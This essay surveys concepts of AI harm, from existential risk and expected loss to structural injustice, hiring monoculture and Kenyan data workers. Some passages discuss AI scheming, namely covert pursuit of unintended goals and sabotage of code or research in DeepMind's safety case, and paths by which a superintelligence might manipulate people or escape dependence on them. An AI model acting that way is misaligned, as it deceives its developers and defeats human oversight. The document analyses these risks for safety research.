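Societies have mostly learned to handle danger by trial and error. Engineers changed reactor designs and procedures after Chernobyl, and governments changed their plans after epidemics. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so precautions against it have to work the first time. Even someone who ignores future generations therefore has a reason to treat a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone as worse than the certain deaths of 8 million people. Survivors of the smaller disaster could at least stop it from happening again.

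Irreversibility also matters because people may be wrong about what is valuable. Bostrom argues that if humanity is deeply unsure of its ultimate aims, it should keep its options open until it understands those aims better, and an existential catastrophe would permanently eliminate those options.

Estimates of such risks can't rest on past cases, and they may be mistaken. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious error. If the chance of disaster given such an error is also one in 1,000, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Bostrom points out that for rare disasters, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

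He also counts some dangers as existential risks even though they turned out to be impossible. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but the people who had to decide could not be sure of that. Kaplan and Garrick make the same point with the example of a man who does not know that someone has put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He sees no risk in reaching in, but anyone who knows about the snake does. Risk in this sense depends on what people know, unlike harm, which depends on what happens to them.

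Acting early has its own dangers. Bostrom warns that governments could use speculative threats to justify oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy precautions might even raise the risk. He thinks few institutions can consistently get things right the first time.

### Severe harm in company safety frameworks

AI companies now use a version of this idea in their own rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", abilities that could give a model a heightened risk of causing severe harm if it had no safeguards. Google sets these levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow each one. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources would cause "additional expected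 harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google releases such a model only after an internal review of the remaining risk, including a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable). The April 2026 version adds a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe".

The wording comes from expected loss, but a threshold works differently. Expected loss treats ten million people losing $100 each the same as a single incident that costs $1 billion, because the totals are equal. A framework for severe harm covers the single incident and leaves the small losses to other policies. Google's framework gives no figure for "severe" or "significant", and its glossary defines neither word.

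An external review published in April 2026 found that the gap has practical consequences. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers praised the decision to publish, though they could not tell whether Google had used the argument to approve a release or meant it only as research. They found no formal definition of severe harm, no thresholds, and no classification of harms by type or likelihood. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the safety case gives some scenarios, such as sabotage of code or research, but not their probabilities or the size of their consequences.

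In another paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It excluded harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, although road crashes kill more than a million people a year and so are among the largest harms by expected loss. The paper also said that society, not the company, should decide where the threshold lies. That is a reasonable view of who has the authority to decide, but Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a threshold, a company must at least say what its own argument covers. For their review, they set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident, after consulting British government guidance and New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models.

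The choice of threshold affects whether the safety case succeeds. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. Barrett and colleagues counter with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike failure exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of it. Google DeepMind could reply that neither accident significantly harmed humanity, and there is no agreed definition to settle whether the examples refute its claim.

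### Whether AI safety should cover every harm

Measuring harm by expected loss gives no obvious reason to limit AI safety to catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against that limit in *What Is AI Safety?* On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They contrast it with a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and an "Engineering Conception", which limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They say many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but speak and act as if the catastrophic one were true.

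They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether using it helps to reduce harm. The catastrophic definition does badly on the first standard, because much technical safety work concerns existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such text. Many predicted catastrophes are also larger versions of problems that researchers already study. The engineering definition excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, even though that work has been central to the field.

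Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how well research communities organised around each definition would reduce harm. They argue that a community that chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent should do better than one that automatically puts some useful projects last. The catastrophic definition also requires researchers who study present systems to show that their results will apply to future ones, which favours people who already worry about catastrophe. And it allows companies to talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harm they do now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

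The argument from explanation is strong and well illustrated by the example of hate speech and bombs. The argument about reducing harm is less convincing because it compares an ideal version of the broad field with restricted versions of the narrow ones. A real community cannot know which projects will prevent the most harm. Specialisation also has benefits, and leaving heart disease out of cancer research doesn't make that research worse.

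Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rule for choosing projects is a form of expected loss. If it used Bostrom's figures for future lives, research on extinction would probably get nearly all the money, and the broad field would look much like the narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that catastrophic risks should come first if work on them prevents the most harm, but they suspect that it does not. Whether they are right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much research can do about it, and neither can be settled by definition.

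Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, but they still exclude questions in AI ethics that are not mainly about reducing harm, such as who may legitimately hold power over others or what a company owes people it has already harmed.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The most serious objection to ranking by expected loss is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) named the problem after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Bostrom later wrote a dialogue in which a mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a reward of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is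 honest, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, which is more than the wallet is worth. If he thinks the chance is lower, the mugger can make up for it by promising a larger reward.

Bostrom's larger estimates of the future raise the same worry. He calculates that if computers could run human minds, the future might hold at least 10⁵² lives. A project with a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of preventing extinction would then be worth a trillion lives, far more than saving everyone alive today. No evidence could distinguish such a chance from zero. But Bostrom concedes that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems, and he offers his principle of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb.

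It is hard to avoid the problem by giving up expected values. Suppose we could save a million lives for certain, but can exchange that for a 99% chance of saving ten million. Each further exchange cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the lives by ten. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000, and further exchanges can make it as small as one likes. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it recommends taking the tiny chance. They show that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles of choice, whether or not one accepts expected utility theory. The alternative, which they call "timidity", at some point means refusing an enormous gain to avoid a very slight fall in probability. The tiny-probability objection therefore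 identifies a real fault in ranking by expected loss, but rival rules have serious faults too.

People who work on existential risk reply that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A Pascal's mugging requires both high stakes and a tiny probability, but people misapply the name to anything with high stakes, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page. Bostrom reported in 2013 that researchers who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Those estimates were subjective and covered every cause. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate for AI alone was 5%. A 5% chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

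A critic can answer that the total risk may be large while any one project makes only a tiny difference to it. The EA Forum entry compares this to voting, which people don't regard as a Pascal's mugging even though one ballot rarely decides an election. The comparison works for a project that reduces the risk by a small but real amount, but not for one whose effect could just as easily be zero or negative. Lowering the risk from 5% to 4.999%, for example, would save 80,000 of the people alive today in expectation.

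The reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Even at a 5% probability, extinction ranks far above a biased loan model by expected loss, and counting future lives makes the loan model's share negligible. Kaplan and Garrick would object to basing policy on such a ranking alone, because they held that nobody can call a risk acceptable or unacceptable without considering the costs and benefits of the available options. A bank that can correct its model for a few thousand dollars has good reason to do so, even though the loss is comparatively small.

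### Doubts about the path to extinction

Sceptics dispute the probability. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued that extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any mental task, was possible but extremely unlikely. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They say that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by changing their environment. None of these fits AI at present, because AI relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably see this and want to keep people alive.

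AI could do without people only if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think each step would give people a chance to intervene. They see the same chance with weapons of mass destruction, which governments would have to put under AI control, and with data centres, which people have to build. A superintelligence might persuade people to do these things for it. To guard against this, Richards and colleagues propose tackling the manipulation and fraud that AI already makes possible.

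They also compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. This objection does not apply directly to Bostrom's 2013 argument, which uses finite numbers, although with a number as large as 10⁵², even a tiny probability can produce an enormous expected loss. Their comparison with asteroids is better. An asteroid could end humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing an impact because it is so improbable. Here the sceptics also weigh probability against magnitude, and they disagree with Bostrom mainly about the probability.

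If extinction requires several things to go wrong in sequence, its probability is the product of each step's probability given the earlier steps. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%, while five at 10% each give one in 100,000. People who agree on what the steps are can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about 3,000. Even the lower estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, so the sceptics' argument greatly reduces the expected loss but does not make it negligible.

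How much these obstacles reduce the expected loss depends on whether people would use their chances to intervene. A company that automates its factories saves money at every stage, and no single stage may look dangerous. Some paths also avoid most of the obstacles. A terrorist group that used a model to design a pathogen would not need robots or superintelligence, and Richards and colleagues agree that misuse of less capable AI could cause mass death. Thresholds such as Google's could serve as the checkpoints Richards and colleagues have in mind, but only if Google says how much harm counts as severe.

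## Harm that comes from social structure: injustice and risk

Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety study harm that results from ordinary conduct, and both call it "structural". For example, a company that automates one more stage of its factory to save money usually does nothing wrong, and neither does a competitor that follows. AI ethics researchers take the word mainly from political philosophy and use it to refer to injustice, while AI safety researchers take it from social science and use it to refer to incentives that lead sensible people to do dangerous things.

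### Sandy's search for a home

The best-known philosophical account is by Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist. Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Sandy, a sales clerk with two children who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job at a suburban mall, so she looks for a home nearer work. The few flats near the mall cost too much, and those she can afford are a long bus ride away, so she puts her savings into a car. The waiting list for a housing subsidy is about two years. She finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, but the landlord, like most landlords, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She has no savings left to pay it and faces homelessness.

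Nobody in the story breaks a rule, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help. Young argues that Sandy's situation is more than bad luck, because a housing market of this kind predictably leaves some people without a decent home. Buyers, lenders, developers and planners follow their own interests within law and custom, and together they produce a shortage that many of them regret. Roads and railway lines built decades ago narrow the choices further. Young defines structural injustices as harms that result from "structural processes in which many people participate". Such processes put some groups under threat of domination or deprivation while most people act within accepted rules.

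As with the refused loan, it is hard to identify anyone who counts as having harmed Sandy under the counterfactual account, because another developer would probably have bought the building if this one had withdrawn.

Courts assign responsibility by looking for someone whose act caused the harm, and finding one culprit usually clears the other suspects. Young calls this the liability model, and would keep it for landlords who let their buildings decay and banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods. But the model treats harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, and in Sandy's city the normal state is itself unjust. Young therefore adds "political responsibility", which is shared by everyone whose actions contribute to the process. It is a responsibility to join with others to change the process, and it carries no blame. How much each person should do depends on their connection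 to the injustice and on their power, privilege and interest. Sandy shares this responsibility too, since tenants have the most at stake and understand best how a reform would affect them.

Young anticipates the complaint that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replies that people are responsible for the injustices their own actions connect them to. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that taking part in an injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. The objection has some force, since a rich foundation with no link to Sandy's city may be better able to help her than a neighbour who has just bought a flat there.

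### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

Young also says little about the laws that allowed the eviction. *State Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) examines which property rules let a landlord evict a mother of two, and which welfare rules failed to keep her housed. Legislators wrote those rules, so at least part of the cause may be traceable to them.

Maeve McKeown, a political theorist, builds this point into a classification in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024):

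- Structural injustice is pure if nobody intends or can foresee it, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it.
- It is avoidable if people can foresee it and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to.
- It is deliberate if powerful agents could remedy it but keep it going because they benefit.

McKeown classes Sandy's case as avoidable, citing the sociologist Matthew Desmond. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, but only 10% of tenants do. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which clothing multinationals sustain by lobbying and by setting lax standards for themselves. She doubts that any case is purely structural injustice, though climate change may come close. In her view, powerful agents who allow or sustain an injustice are morally responsible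 for it, whereas responsibility in Young's sense carries no blame.

Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown leaves "injustice" undefined and does not analyse intention closely enough. The analysis of intention matters when, for example, a clothing company wants cheap shirts and merely accepts that its workers stay poor. Whether their poverty is deliberate depends on whether a known side effect counts as intended.

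### Why a fair algorithm may not be enough

Many researchers test algorithms with disparity metrics, numbers that compare how a system treats two or more groups. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, uses Young to argue that this approach is too narrow. The metrics rest on ideals of distributive justice, so they assess whether an algorithm distributes loans or medical care fairly but don't explain why one group has less money to repay a loan. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) makes a similar case about healthcare, arguing that AI bias lies in how systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities.

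*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) uses a mortgage model to show how the problem can persist. A lender applies the same cut-off to both groups and approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above it. Borrowers who pay on time become more likely to repay in future, and those who pay late become less likely. Applicants who are refused see no change in their chance of repaying.

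Suppose a timely payment raises a borrower's chance of repaying by 5 percentage points and a late one lowers it by 10. People in the richer group start with a 90% chance and gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points on average. Those in the poorer group start at 70% and gain 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 points. Approving everyone therefore widens the gap from 20 points to 23. Approving only the richer group widens it to 23.5, and approving nobody leaves it at 20 but the richer group loses its gains. No cut-off narrows the gap, but if the penalty for late payment did not apply to the poorer group, its members would also gain 3.5 points and the gap would stay at 20. Zhang and Hosoi use the term "structural intervention" for changing the consequences of a decision in this way.

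In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should measure conditions such as school funding and air quality as well as race and sex. In their model of college admissions, applicants' preparation depends on whether they live in a rich or a poor region, and race makes no further difference. They show that in this model a policy based on race alone can create new structural injustice. For instance, a majority applicant from the poor region went to the same bad schools as minority applicants there but gets no help.

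In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply Young's account to AI research itself. Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, and high scores bring citations, customers and trust. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, so a laboratory gains little on the leaderboards by paying for data in a less common language. Speakers of that language get worse models as a result, even though each laboratory's decision is defensible on its own.

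Branford and Kraft find four of the five "faces of oppression" that Young described in 1990 in AI benchmarking. They argue that rich companies exploit other researchers by profiting from their work on benchmarks, and that groups that cannot afford the computing power to compete are marginalised. They consider users powerless because users must trust scores they cannot check, and they see cultural imperialism when one group's idea of a good answer is treated as a neutral standard. They call the injustice avoidable because the wealthy laboratories behind the most popular benchmarks could change the practice. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but "oppression" seems too strong a word for what happens to a researcher whose benchmark nobody uses. They also do not measure how much the neglected users lose.

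### Danger without an accident or a villain

AI safety researchers took "structural" from a different source. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also ask how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

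Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent but disputed view, Europe's railways helped cause it, even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them. On this view, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

AI could change incentives in a similar way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI systems.

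Incentives also shape how AI is built and used. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

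Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Within a country, regulation and liability law can reduce the pressure. No higher authority exists between countries, so governments have to agree on norms, monitor each other and punish violations. They sometimes manage this, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Later work on gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk develops related ideas. "Systemic risk" in EU law is a separate category for the most capable general-purpose models.

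### Whether "accident" and "misuse" are sound categories

In a discussion of his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, even though developers may have known the danger and gone ahead. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests nobody was at fault. Krueger calls this a good point, but worries that "accident" implies developers need only be more careful, even though their incentives will push them to be less careful.

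A third researcher, Steven Byrnes, wants to keep a term for cases where an AI does something its designers never wanted. But he agrees that accident and misuse do not cover every case. In his example, two countries are at war, each with an AI that helps it try to win, as its generals want, and the fighting kills everyone.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a third category beside accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, because most disasters have several kinds of cause. The discussion below the post suggests a finer scale from law, running from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents nobody could have expected. This scale works better than two categories for judging people, and the Uber engineers would probably count as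 reckless. But it doesn't explain why they took the risk, so a regulator who wants to prevent another crash still has to study their incentives.

### How the two ideas differ

| | Structural injustice (Young) | Structural risk (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A just society, since the normal state may itself be unjust | The danger that would exist under different incentives |
| Victims | People in weak social positions | Possibly everyone, including the powerful |
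| Responsibility | Shared by all who take part, without blame | A secondary question, after which change would lower the risk |
| Remedy | Collective action, often led by those who suffer the harm | Regulation, liability law and agreements between states |

The two accounts of how harm is caused are very similar. *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* describes a kind homeowner in Sandy's city who acts under "a system of constraints and incentives" that they did not choose, and the same description would fit an engineer at Uber. The accounts differ more in the baselines they use to judge harm. To someone who fears nuclear war, a stable arrangement between rivals is a success. Young objects to stable arrangements such as the housing market, which harms people like Sandy year after year even when it is working normally.

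### One hiring model for many employers

Suppose ten employers consider the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 200 of them. If the ten programs make independent mistakes, the chance that a given person is rejected by all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same program, the same 200 people are rejected by every employer. Both cases produce 2,000 wrongful rejections, so counting rejections would not reveal the difference.

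Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. The largest study of it, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined real decisions on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and for each job a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, which usually meant rejection.

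American regulators compare selection rates job by job and treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Among the positions with enough data, about 11% failed this test for Black applicants, and more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the positions that failed. The failures don't show up when all jobs are combined, because the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90.

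An ethics researcher who follows Young would see a group at risk of being shut out wherever its members apply. Each employer buys a legal product that saves time, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from its models. But the models favour people who play its games like existing staff, so they may repeat past hiring patterns. If one employer drops the software, a rejected applicant will still face it at other employers. In McKeown's terms, the injustice looks avoidable, because a single supplier could change the models for all its clients. That also makes responsibility much easier to trace than in Sandy's housing market.

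A safety researcher would notice that when employers share a hiring algorithm, one flaw can make them all fail at once. The term "monoculture" recalls fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy, although *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) warns against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises a formal result from 2021 that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than if each used its own, less accurate method. When one firm hires the top applicant, a rival with the same ranking gets the next name on the list, while an independent assessment might have found someone the list undervalued. Even so, each firm may do better by choosing the more accurate program, and a firm that receives thousands of applications can hardly go back to reading them all by hand while its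 competitors automate.

The total loss may be small, however. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare could fall in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. This should reassure someone worried about the market's overall efficiency, but it does not address concern for the 200 people with no interviews.

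The two readings also lead to different remedies. If employers shared a program that rejected every group at the same rate, this would remove the group's disadvantage but not the correlated failure. If they instead bought ten different programs that all marked down the same minority, mistakes about individuals would be less correlated, but the minority would still do worse everywhere.

### Whether either idea can replace the other

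A safety researcher could include Sandy's homelessness in a calculation of expected loss, but the calculation would miss Young's distinction between injustice and misfortune, because the entry would be the same if lightning had destroyed her home. The concept of injustice cannot replace the concept of structural risk either, because two equally powerful states that dominate nobody could still frighten each other into a nuclear war.

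In his chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff defines a structural harm as an unfortunate outcome of structural processes, and counts it as an injustice only if there is an identifiable reason to call it one. This distinction offers a way to connect structural risk and structural injustice. Structural risk can then be understood as the chance of any structural harm, and structural injustice as a structural harm that meets Wolff's further condition.

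Some philosophers doubt that describing social structure adds anything to a description of what individuals do. In *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales*, Sankaran (2021) replies that some morally important features of society appear only at large scale. Sankaran gives historical examples in which people had similar motives but different institutions led to different results. The shared hiring model supports this view, since no employer acting alone can reject someone from every job.

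### Evidence of a structural cause

Sankaran's examples suggest testing whether harm falls when the rules or incentives change but the people stay the same. The South Bronx programme comes close to such a test, because it gave tenants lawyers without replacing the landlords. But the 86% figure has no comparison group, and some of those tenants might have kept their homes anyway.

An investigator can also replace one person and leave the rules alone. If the harm continues, that person was not the decisive cause. This does not prove that incentives were to blame, so the investigator needs both tests. If every clerk in a city is prejudiced, replacing one will not get the woman in the earlier example her loan, but the cause is widespread prejudice.

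For hiring, Bommasani and colleagues compared actual rejections with those expected if decisions were independent. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, more than chance would predict. Some of this may reflect real differences between applicants, since a weak candidate would do badly under ten separate programs too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that in an earlier study, which sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But that study used invented applicants, who probably differed less from one another than real ones do.

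The simulation by Bommasani and colleagues is more informative. The models always give the same answer to the same input, so the researchers could calculate how each applicant would have done in every job. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would still have to score the same people with programs from separate suppliers. Nobody can run such tests for nuclear war, and the evidence comes largely from cases like the outbreak of war in 1914, whose causes historians still dispute.

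## Harm done in making AI: labour, data, energy and land

The borrowers, defendants and job applicants in the earlier cases lose out because of what an AI system decides or writes about them. Building and running the system also harms other people, such as workers who label its training data and people who live beside the power plants that supply its computers. Many researchers in AI ethics count these production harms as part of the harm AI does, however well the finished system behaves.

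They reason that a company needs labelled data and electricity as much as it needs code, and that supplying them harms somebody. Anyone who judges a system only by its outputs will count all its benefits but leave out the harm done in making it. Production harms also don't need to be forecast, because they have already happened.

### The argument and where it came from

Kate Crawford, who helped introduce the distinction between allocative and representational harm, made the best-known version of this argument in *Atlas of AI* (2021). Crawford describes AI as an extractive industry that takes minerals and energy from the earth, cheap labour from workers, and data from people who never agreed to supply it. The book covers a lithium mine in Nevada, an Amazon warehouse, and collections of police mug shots that researchers used to test facial recognition. In Crawford's view, the harm falls mainly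 on people with little power and the profits go to a few companies, so AI also concentrates power.

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, explains why so much of the labour stays hidden. Gray and Suri studied people in the United States and India who did small online tasks such as labelling images. Customers usually assume software did this work. Each advance in automation creates new tasks that software can't yet do, and companies hire people by the task until the software catches up. The need for human work therefore persists even though particular jobs don't last. Workers also take on burdens that an employer would normally carry, such as the unpaid hours they spend looking for the next task. Many of them valued the flexible hours, and Gray and Suri wanted to improve the work rather than abolish it.

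Both books draw on older traditions. Karl Marx argued that the price of a product hides the conditions in which people made it. In labour studies, Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) described how managers split skilled work into small, closely timed tasks, which makes workers easier to replace. The environmental justice movement grew in the United States after 1982, when mostly Black residents of Warren County, North Carolina, protested against a toxic landfill. In 1987, a United Church of Christ study found that race predicted the location of hazardous waste sites better than any other factor it tested. These traditions compare what people bear with what they would bear under a fair arrangement. A job or a power plant can therefore look harmful even if the local economy would be poorer without it.

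### Kenyan data workers

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. Sama's staff labelled the passages so that OpenAI could train a detector for such material, and OpenAI later built the detector into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

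The workers and Sama disagree on most of the details. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. Perrigo calculated take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its infrastructure and other costs. All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

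Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI had also asked it to collect violent and sexual images. Some workers lost their jobs, and most of the others moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, the staff replied that "it was a way to provide for our families".

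That reply raises a problem for the counterfactual account of harm. If labelling was better for a worker, on balance, than any other available job, hiring that worker did no harm on this account. Philosophers use the term "mutually beneficial exploitation" for a deal that benefits both sides but treats one of them unfairly. A critic can choose a different baseline, such as the same job with a lower quota and better counselling. The job did harm compared with that baseline. The comparison seems fair because OpenAI could have paid for these changes out of a contract worth only about $200,000.

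The medical evidence comes from a different group, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama between 2019 and 2023. A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital assessed 144 of the 185 moderators who were then suing Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, and classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Medical reports in the case describe a target of 70 seconds per item, which managers later cut to 50, or 576 items in eight hours. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) adds that at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Meta declined to discuss the medical reports, but said that its contracts set expectations on counselling and pay and that moderators could blur graphic images.

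These moderators volunteered for assessment and had a financial interest in the result, so the figure may not hold for everyone who did the job. But 81% of the 144 assessed is about 117 people, so 63% of all 185 claimants would have severe PTSD even if none of the 41 who were not assessed had it. It is harder to say how far this is a harm of AI, because the moderators' main task was to remove posts, which a social network would need even if nobody used the results to train software. The evidence for the OpenAI project is four interviews. Similar material probably causes similar injuries, but the 81% figure is not an estimate for people who label AI training data.

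Other Kenyans have labelled disturbing images specifically for AI. Ephantus Kanyugi told AFP (2025) that labellers had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people to outline them, and that nobody provided mental health support.

### Lawsuits and organising

The former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Many more moderators sued the next year, after Sama closed its moderation hub. They said they had lost their jobs for trying to form a union, and that Meta's next contractor had blacklisted them. Meta argued that it had never employed the moderators and that the Kenyan labour court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial. In April 2026, the labour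 court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify in the joined cases of Motaung and 187 others, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Odongo reports that almost 190 moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million.

*Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took the dispute to Kenya's president. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, reported that Parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for breaches of labour and human rights.

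More than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union in May 2023. Data labellers found it difficult to set up a union, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association, which had 800 members within months. Its vice-president, Kanyugi, says in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that most members keep their membership secret for fear of reprisals. Its president, Joan Kinyua, describes in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) how labellers could work a full month without pay and have nobody to report it to.

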